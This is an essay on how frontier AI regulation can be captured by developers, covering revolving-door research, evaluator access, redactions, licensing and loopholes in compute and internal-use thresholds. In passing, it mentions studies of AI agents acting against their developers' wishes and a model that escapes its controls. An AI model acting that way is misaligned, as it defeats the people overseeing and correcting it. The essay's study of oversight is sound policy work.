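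For a major study, OTA's staff convened a panel of company experts, academics and campaigners, commissioned papers and sent drafts out for review. The panel advised, but the staff decided what went into the final text. They normally set out several options for Congress without recommending one.

In 1984 OTA published a paper by the physicist Ashton Carter, later secretary of defense, on President Reagan's plan to shoot down Soviet missiles from space. Carter had worked with classified information and concluded that a near-perfect defence was too remote a prospect to guide national policy. The Pentagon office in charge of the programme wanted OTA to withdraw the paper. OTA had outside experts review it again and stood by it.

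OTA's work could also affect what a law covered. In 1983 it found little scientific evidence that lie detectors worked for screening employees. Five years later Congress barred most private employers from using them that way, with exceptions for some security and drug companies. Unions and civil liberties groups had also campaigned for the ban, so it wasn't due to OTA alone.

Republicans won both houses of Congress in 1994 after promising to shrink government, and they started with Congress itself. They argued that other bodies did work similar to that of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) and that its reports often arrived too late. TheDELAY complaint was fair, since a full study could take two years. Some conservatives also resented OTA's papers on missile defence. Congress stopped funding the office in 1995 but never repealed the law that created it.

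No single body took its place. The Congressional Research Service answers members' questions and writes short reports. The Government Accountability Office began trying out technology assessments in 2002 and set up a dedicated science and technology team in 2019. That team now has more than 100 people, but it has to divide them between technology assessments and audits of federal science programmes.

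The House cut its committee staff by about a third in 1995, the same year the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) closed. Congress lost several kinds of expertise at once, so it is hard to tell which loss led to weak technology laws.

### Pay and the revolving door

No government can match what AI companies pay. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that technical workers at the top companies can easily earn seven figures. That is roughly ten times the top of the EU's advertised range. Some staff at the UK's AI Security Institute turned down multimillion-dollar packages for what they call a "tour of duty", but the institute says it still has to add a "technical talent allowance" to the normal civil service salary.

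People on a tour of duty expect to leave, often for a company they have tested or regulated. They may go easy on a future employer, or they may work harder to impress one. Studies of other industries have found both effects.

Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018) found in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* that US patent examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them, and were also more lenient towards other firms that might have hired them.

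In *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia and colleagues (2015) found mostly the opposite at the Securities and Exchange Commission. They traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts. Lawyers who later joined private law firms had generally pursued their cases more aggressively, perhaps to show their skill. Those based in Washington showed some signs of leniency.

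A company benefits directly from a generous patent examiner, whereas a law firm wants to hire lawyers who win cases. An engineer who breaks a model's safeguards in six hours is like the lawyer, because every developer wants to hire people with that skill. An official who decides whether a training run counts towards the threshold is closer to the examiner. If she interprets the definition in a company's favour, the company knows she did it, but few outsiders notice. This suggests that restrictions on later jobs matter more for people who interpret definitions than for people who test models, though that is an inference from other industries and nobody has yet measured it in AI.

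Technical staff could also gain from making rules complicated. In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi (2014) found that more US regulators left for the industry when enforcement was intense, which would be surprising if regulators were simply trading leniency for jobs. They suggest that banks may be paying for knowledge of the rules, which could be worth more when the rules are complicated. Similarly, an official who had written a 50-page method for counting FLOP would be very useful to the companies that had to follow it.

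Shares create a more immediate conflict of interest than the prospect of a future job. Ian Hogarth, who chairs the UK institute, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining. Former employees of developers often hold shares too. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and in May 2026 The Star reported that it could soon be worth $900 billion. At that value, a $100,000 holding from early 2023 would have become $22.5 million, ignoring dilution, which is more than any public salary could offset.

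### Shared training and outlook

Many government technical experts gained their expertise at the companies they now examine. The UK institute's chief technology officer used to lead a team at OpenAI, and its chief scientist came from Google DeepMind. Paul Christiano, who heads AI safety at CAISI, once led alignment work at OpenAI. The EU office recruited one early member of its safety unit from Google and another from the UK institute, and at least two of the office's staff have left for jobs in industry.

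Having worked at an AI company is more likely to affect what government technical staff choose to measure than to make them lenient. Some people leave these companies because they think the companies are careless, and they know where to look for problems. But engineers who have spent years watching benchmark scores may choose a benchmark when they have to write a legal definition, as a banker might choose the bank's own risk model.

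The obvious correction is for governments to hire from other fields. An air pollution inspector might ask why the developer chooses the day of the test. A bank examiner would probably ask how often the developer's past estimates were too low.

CAISI's mission also favors American industry. The government made it industry's main point of contact and told it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Its evaluators may be fair, but they would be in an awkward position if their findings supported a stricter European definition.

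### Which kinds of independence matter

Salary is the easiest part to get right, since governments already pay the staff of all these bodies. The EPIC Act, a bill before Congress, would loosen that arrangement slightly by creating a foundation through which companies and charities could support NIST's work, including fellowships. IFP favours the idea but wants public money to pay for CAISI's core tasks. Industry funding might be harmless for a chemist who studies proteins, but it shouldn't pay for a fellow who checks developers' compute figures.

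The access staff need depends on the definition. To check whether a model has passed a compute threshold, they need training records, which the UK institute doesn't receive. To check a dangerous capability, they need the model itself, preferably without its safeguards. To check in-house use, they need logs of what the model did and who approved it. Only the EU office can demand information and models by law. The others have to stay on good terms with developers, and an evaluator who embarrasses a company could receive its next model late. Embedded private evaluators face a similar problem.

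Government technical staff need careers that are independent of politicians as well as companies. CAISI's experts did not owe their jobs to developers, but the White House could still remove a director within days because of where he had worked. The two bills that Transformer describes would write CAISI into law, which would make it harder to abolish but would not by itself protect its director.

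Freedom to publish may be the most valuable protection for definitions, because it lets outsiders see when someone has overruled the experts. In June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments, according to Transformer, and the Office of Senator Budd (2026) wrote to two White House officials about reports of the order. The restriction doesn't seem to have covered everything, since NIST's website has an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released that month. The UK institute also shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies.

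The good reasons for keeping a working anthrax recipe secret don't apply to a memo on whether synthetic data should count towards a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. If staff could publish that memo before a minister or legislature settled the wording, the public could see whether the final definition had moved towards what a developer asked for, against the engineers' advice.

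## Procedures, access to evidence and definitions that can be updated

Technical staff help officials judge what developers tell them. Other countermeasures change what information officials receive or how long a bad definition stays in force. Legal scholars designed many of these measures for older agencies, and some suit AI much better than others.

### Keeping absent groups in the process

The simplest of Wagner's remedies for information capture is a page limit on comments, like the one appeals courts set for briefs. One trade association had sent the EPA comments that filled about a foot and a half of shelf. When a court made it cut its case to 100 pages, it conceded that on many points it had been "just whining". AI lawmaking hardly has this problem yet, since only one of the 17 experts Wei interviewed mentioned information overload. A limit would matter more once New York's office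 starts writing detailed rules.

Wagner's most ambitious proposal is that judges reviewing a rule look first at who took part in making it. At present, an agency has most to fear from whoever files the most objections. Under the proposal, if companies and public interest groups were both active throughout, the judge would mostly leave the rule alone. If one side dominated the process and then sued anyway, the judge would presume against that side. If a group with a real stake had lacked the money or knowledge to take part, the judge would examine the rule closely. Wagner suggests the threshold for imbalance might be four to one, ten to one or even 25 to one. The EPA's early contacts on air toxics, at about 120 to one, exceeded all three.

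Wagner points out weaknesses in the idea. Companies might gain by driving a group out completely, because a group that files no comments usually can't sue. Some groups might hold back their comments to get a stricter review later. In AI, judges would also struggle to sort participants into sides, because many think tank researchers have worked for developers or go on to join them.

In *Testimony* to a House subcommittee, Wagner (2021) offered a narrower version. Courts would give an agency extra deference on policy and facts if it could show rigorous public deliberation, but not for clear errors in reading the statute. This fits better with *Loper Bright*, which required judges to interpret statutes for themselves. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations is mostly a matter of policy and fact, but the meaning of "deploy" is a question of law, which a judge would decide independently no matter who had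 taken part in the deliberation.

Governments can also appoint an advocate to speak for people who are absent. According to Stein's *Perilous Proxies*, US states often do this for households when regulators set utility prices, but the federal versions from the 1970s were short-lived. An advocate can also serve the wrong people. Congress created an office to speak for small businesses in rulemaking, but Wagner cites research by the Center for Progressive Reform, a think tank, which found that large businesses dominate the process. A public advocate on AI would have a harder job than a utility advocate, whose clients mostly want lower bills. The public wants both protection from rare disasters and cheap, useful software, and the advocate would have to decide how much of one to give up for the other.

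*Regulatory Contrarians* (McDonnell and Schwarcz, 2011) describes a similar role in financial regulation. A regulatory contrarian has privileged access to a regulator but some independence in budget, staff or priorities, and its job is to report what the regulator is getting wrong. Ombudsmen, consumer representatives, investigators and research offices can all do this. They have only the power to persuade, and the paper claims only that they modestly reduce the risk that regulators will fail to make new rules or revise old ones. A contrarian attached to New York's office could publish a yearly list of dangerous models that the definitions missed and harmless ones that they caught. It would need protection from dismissal, which CAISI's director did not have.

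### Logs of meetings and drafts

Contact logs look more useful for AI than page limits, because developers seem to rely more on private meetings and circulated drafts than on long comments. In her testimony, Wagner asked for a record of every communication that informs a proposed rule, including those from other parts of government. The entries have to be specific to be useful. A reader learns almost nothing from "Discussed definitions with Company A", but a critic who reads "Company A asked us to exclude synthetic data that it publishes, and gave no figures" can look for the change in the next draft and ask what justified it.

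Wagner's rules would bind agencies, but legislatures have written most AI definitions. Congressional offices had Anthropic's draft bill before the public did, and an agency log would not have revealed this. A legislature could require members who introduce a bill to attach any outside draft they worked from. Some of the more careful companies would avoid this disclosure by explaining what they want by phone.

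Wagner would also give officials time to think before the lobbying starts. A small team would draft a first proposal from the statute, without contact with companies, the agency's lawyers or political appointees. The team could still ask for specific information. Without it, a team working on AI would make mistakes, because it wouldn't know how developers generate synthetic data or count discarded runs. Outside experts would review the proposal, the agency would publish it, and officials would later have to explain any significant departure from it. The EU's April 2025 working paper served a similar purpose, because anyone could compare its threshold of 10²² FLOP with the final 10²³.

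### Evidence that developers hold

Balanced participation doesn't help much when only the developer knows the deciding fact. In that case, officials can demand the evidence, as the EU's AI Office now has the power to do. In her testimony, Wagner recommended that agencies get full studies from companies instead of summaries, and that companies disclose how much control they had over the researchers. She cited medical research in which manufacturer-funded studies tended to favour the manufacturer's product more than publicly funded studies did. California only asks large AI developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments.

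The FRONTIER Act, a US House bill, would go further for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. They would have to give a licensed evaluator unredacted records and access to staff and systems, or pay up to $1 million a day. The evaluator would have to describe any material limits on its access in its report. Federal officials could then ask for the full report and its supporting material.

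Employees are another source of evidence. An engineer may know that her company left discarded synthetic data out of its compute total, which an outsider would be very unlikely to discover. The June 2026 draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act included whistleblower protections, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), but the July bill has no section on them. The bill does let any member of the public report a safety incident confidentially, so the engineer could report a model that escaped its controls. But a miscounted training run isn't a safety incident under the bill, and the bill doesn't protect her if her employer discovers that she made a report.

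### Evaluators inside the companies

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees access to its internal tools, along with company equipment and desks in its offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes but can require some redactions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators. It says evaluators must be independent, which rules out owning shares in the company or depending on it financially.

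A month earlier, SE Gyges (2026) had argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR could not do the job because it has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. Anthropic's chief executive had compared the arrangement to supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those companies' staff. SE Gyges thinks an accountant with similar ties would probably have to step aside.

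METR's first big report after the announcement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), gave both sides some support. It states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. But METR had negotiated the right to say so, and could share its main conclusions about risk freely. Redactions had mattered much less in an earlier pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), they hid nothing important to its conclusions except where the report noted it.

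The difference may be due to the subject matter. The pilot examined whether AI agents inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes, while the later report dealt with how fast Anthropic was improving its models, which competitors would find useful to know. That is a bad sign for scope definitions, because Anthropic lists compute and training information among the facts it considers commercially sensitive, and a compute threshold depends on those facts.

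The public still learned something from this access. In its public report in August, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company put its central estimate just below two in a confidential version and thought the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in that version. If a law imposed a duty at a factor of two, an official who had read only the public statement might have thought the company was well below the threshold.

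The FRONTIER Act would replace some of this goodwill with legal duties:

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who sets the scope | Who can redact |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic's criteria rule out financial dependence on the company | Anthropic decides what access to give | Anthropic, but METR can disclose that it did so |
| Yearly audit under the FRONTIER Act | The developer, but never according to the result | The bill: the auditor checks whether the developer followed its own framework | The developer, which must give reasons |
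| Licensed evaluator under the FRONTIER Act | The developer hires the evaluator; regulations would cover its funding | The bill, and a plan that the government approves | The developer, on listed grounds; officials can ask for a review |

According to Anthropic, companies pledged under the White House accord to "partner with independent external auditors or evaluators". That wording would let a company hire an auditor, write its terms of reference and redact what it disliked, so a lot will depend on the contracts. OpenAI's four embedded assessors, like METR at Anthropic, are there because the company agreed to it. All of these contracts should at least give assessors the right METR has to say when a redaction removed important evidence.

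### Licences or competition

Evaluators under the FRONTIER Act would need a government licence. An applicant would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit its tests and methods for approval. An evaluator could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be too dangerous, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. The Government Accountability Office would report every year on whether evaluators were still independent. Anthropic's draft bill would instead let evaluators certify themselves.

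Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, favours licensing because evaluators can change their methods as the technology changes, which is harder when a statute contains detailed technical standards. Hashim quotes a related criticism of Anthropic's draft from Nat Purser of AVERI, an AI auditing institute, who argued that a federal law overriding state safety laws should at least create rules that can evolve. Industry critics have a different complaint. In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, one objected to the June draft's "aggressive auditing regime".

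Licensing also lets evaluators write a definition. The bill's standard is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and each evaluator's plan would state which tests decide this. Developers would pay the evaluators and might find them easier to influence than Congress.

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes several competing private verifiers that the government would authorise and oversee. Developers could choose whether to join, and those that did would get protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Ball considers a single central regulator a poor choice for reasons of practicality and political economy. Capture is the clearest example of a political economy problem, because a company that wins over the only regulator gets its definition applied to everyone. With five verifiers,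 it would have to win over all five, and officials could compare their results.

But a developer that chooses its own verifier needs only one lenient one. Suppose each verifier has a one in five chance of adopting a weak definition, independently of the others. A single regulator would do so 20 per cent of the time. With five verifiers, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67

and every developer could then go to that one. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against such a race to the bottom. If officials could recognise the lenient verifier and expel it, competition would keep its advantages. But they would need enough expertise to judge the definitions, and the office that issued the licences would become the one worth capturing. Officials could also assign verifiers to developers by lot. Each developer would then have a 20 per cent chance of getting a weak definition on average,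 and could not plan on it.

Ziosi and colleagues note that Ball has since joined OpenAI. The argument has to be judged on its merits either way, and it is strongest where the government, not the developer, picks the verifier.

### Closing the ways round a definition

A company that can't change a definition may still find a way to fall outside it. The US House of Representatives bill has several clauses meant to prevent this. Operations used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards a model's total, so a developer can't stop just short of 10²⁶ operations and finish training under another name. Affiliates' revenue and spending also count, so a developer can't avoid the definition by splitting into smaller companies. An emergency order against a model also covers modified versions and later models trained largely on its outputs.

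That last clause would cover distillation, which the bill's definition of a frontier model leaves out. But it applies only once the government has found that a catastrophe is imminent. If the bill used the same words in its main definition, every small company that trained a model on a large model's answers might have to find out how much compute the large model had used.

The affiliate clause also has a gap. It describes companies that control one another "through an intermediary" but doesn't mention direct control, so read literally, it leaves out a subsidiary that the developer owns outright. A court would probably fill the gap, but a company just below a threshold could argue for the literal reading.

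A definition that combines two tests can close gaps or open them, depending on whether it joins the tests with "and" or "or". Under the bill, a frontier developer counts as "large" only if it meets both the $50 million revenue test and the $1 billion spending test. A laboratory that spends $3 billion and sells nothing would therefore avoid the yearly audit and the reports on internal use. Yet a company that keeps its best model for its own research is the kind that might have no revenue. Changing "and" to "or" would cover it, but would also cover a company with $60 million in revenue that had trained one big model cheaply.

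Ball would regulate the companies at the frontier instead of models, covering everything those companies build for internal or public use. He points out that many thresholds failed to capture the first reasoning models, and that developers update their models almost weekly. Such a rule is much harder to evade by renaming a model or keeping it in-house. But it would miss a small company that became dangerous by copying a large one, so a compute or capability test would still be useful alongside it.

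### Redrafting "extensively"

In California and New York, a review of safeguards depends on the undefined phrase "extensively internally". A tighter version might read:

> A developer uses a frontier model extensively if, for any purpose except testing it in an isolated environment, the developer or an affiliate lets the model or a modified version of it change production code, start training runs or instruct other AI systems without a person's approval, or uses more than 1 per cent of its computing capacity in any month to run it. The developer must keep logs of this use for two years.

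| Added phrase | Evasion it closes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| "or an affiliate" | Moving the model to a sister company whose staff use it | The developer has to track use across the whole group |
| "except testing it in an isolated environment" | Calling useful work a test | Some honest safety tests need real systems and would trigger the review |
| "or a modified version of it" | Making a small change and treating the result as a new model | Engineers have to keep records for dozens of experimental versions |
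| "change production code, start training runs or instruct other AI systems" | Counting users instead of what the model can do | The list will miss powers that nobody has yet thought of |
| "more than 1 per cent of its computing capacity" | Having staff approve everything without looking | The number is arbitrary and will age |
| "keep logs" | Claiming that nobody knows how much the model did | The logs are sensitive, and the company has to protect them |

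The redraft includes a compute test because approval is easy to fake. An employee who approved 5,000 actions in an eight-hour day would have less than six seconds for each. The redraft would cover 20 researchers who let thousands of copies start training runs unsupervised, but not 4,000 employees who each ask a few questions a week, provided their combined use stayed under 1 per cent.

Legislators could write most of this test from general knowledge, but they would need developers' help with the 1 per cent threshold. If ordinary office use already takes 3 per cent of companies' capacity, every company would exceed it. For a company with 500,000 chips, 1 per cent is 5,000, enough to run a great many copies of a model. The percentage also permits more use as the company expands. An evaluator with METR's access could check a developer's answer, if the company didn't redact it.

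### Who can change the number

Someone has to be able to revise a numerical threshold, and each revision gives developers another chance to influence it. During California's yearly review, companies can lobby the Department of Technology over its recommendation and then the Legislature over whether to adopt it. In the EU, the Commission can change the compute threshold through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or national governments object. This process is quicker, but by August 2026 the Commission had not used it to revise the 10²⁵ threshold.

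The FRONTIER Act would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce raise the thresholds but not lower them. The Under Secretary would have to review them at least every two years and publish each decision with its reasons. The bill requires the review to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, although those are a reason to lower the compute threshold. An Under Secretary who found that models trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations had become dangerous could publish the finding but could not bring them under the law.

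A one-way power also encourages lobbying. Developers would lose little by asking for an increase at every review, while their opponents could at best keep the existing number. If each review had a one in four chance of producing an increase, the chance of at least one increase over five reviews in ten years would be 1 − 0.75⁵, or about 76 per cent. Some increases would be justified, especially in the revenue threshold, which inflation erodes.

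The office making these decisions might also be weak. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that a single line in the bill's definitions creates the Under Secretary's post. The June draft had authorised $100 million a year for three years and special pay for technical experts, but the July bill has neither. The new office would have 180 days to write rules on safety frameworks, evaluators and modified models, all through notice and comment. Wagner expects companies to gain the most influence under these conditions.

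A narrower power would be safer. Congress could let officials raise or lower a threshold by no more than a factor of ten, and require them to publish every request for a change alongside their decision. It could also make each change expire after three years unless officials justified it again, although lobbyists would then return every three years. A threshold set by a formula, such as a tenth of the largest model's compute, would need no regular decisions. But it would rise with the largest model, whether or not the models that the law no longer covered had become safer.
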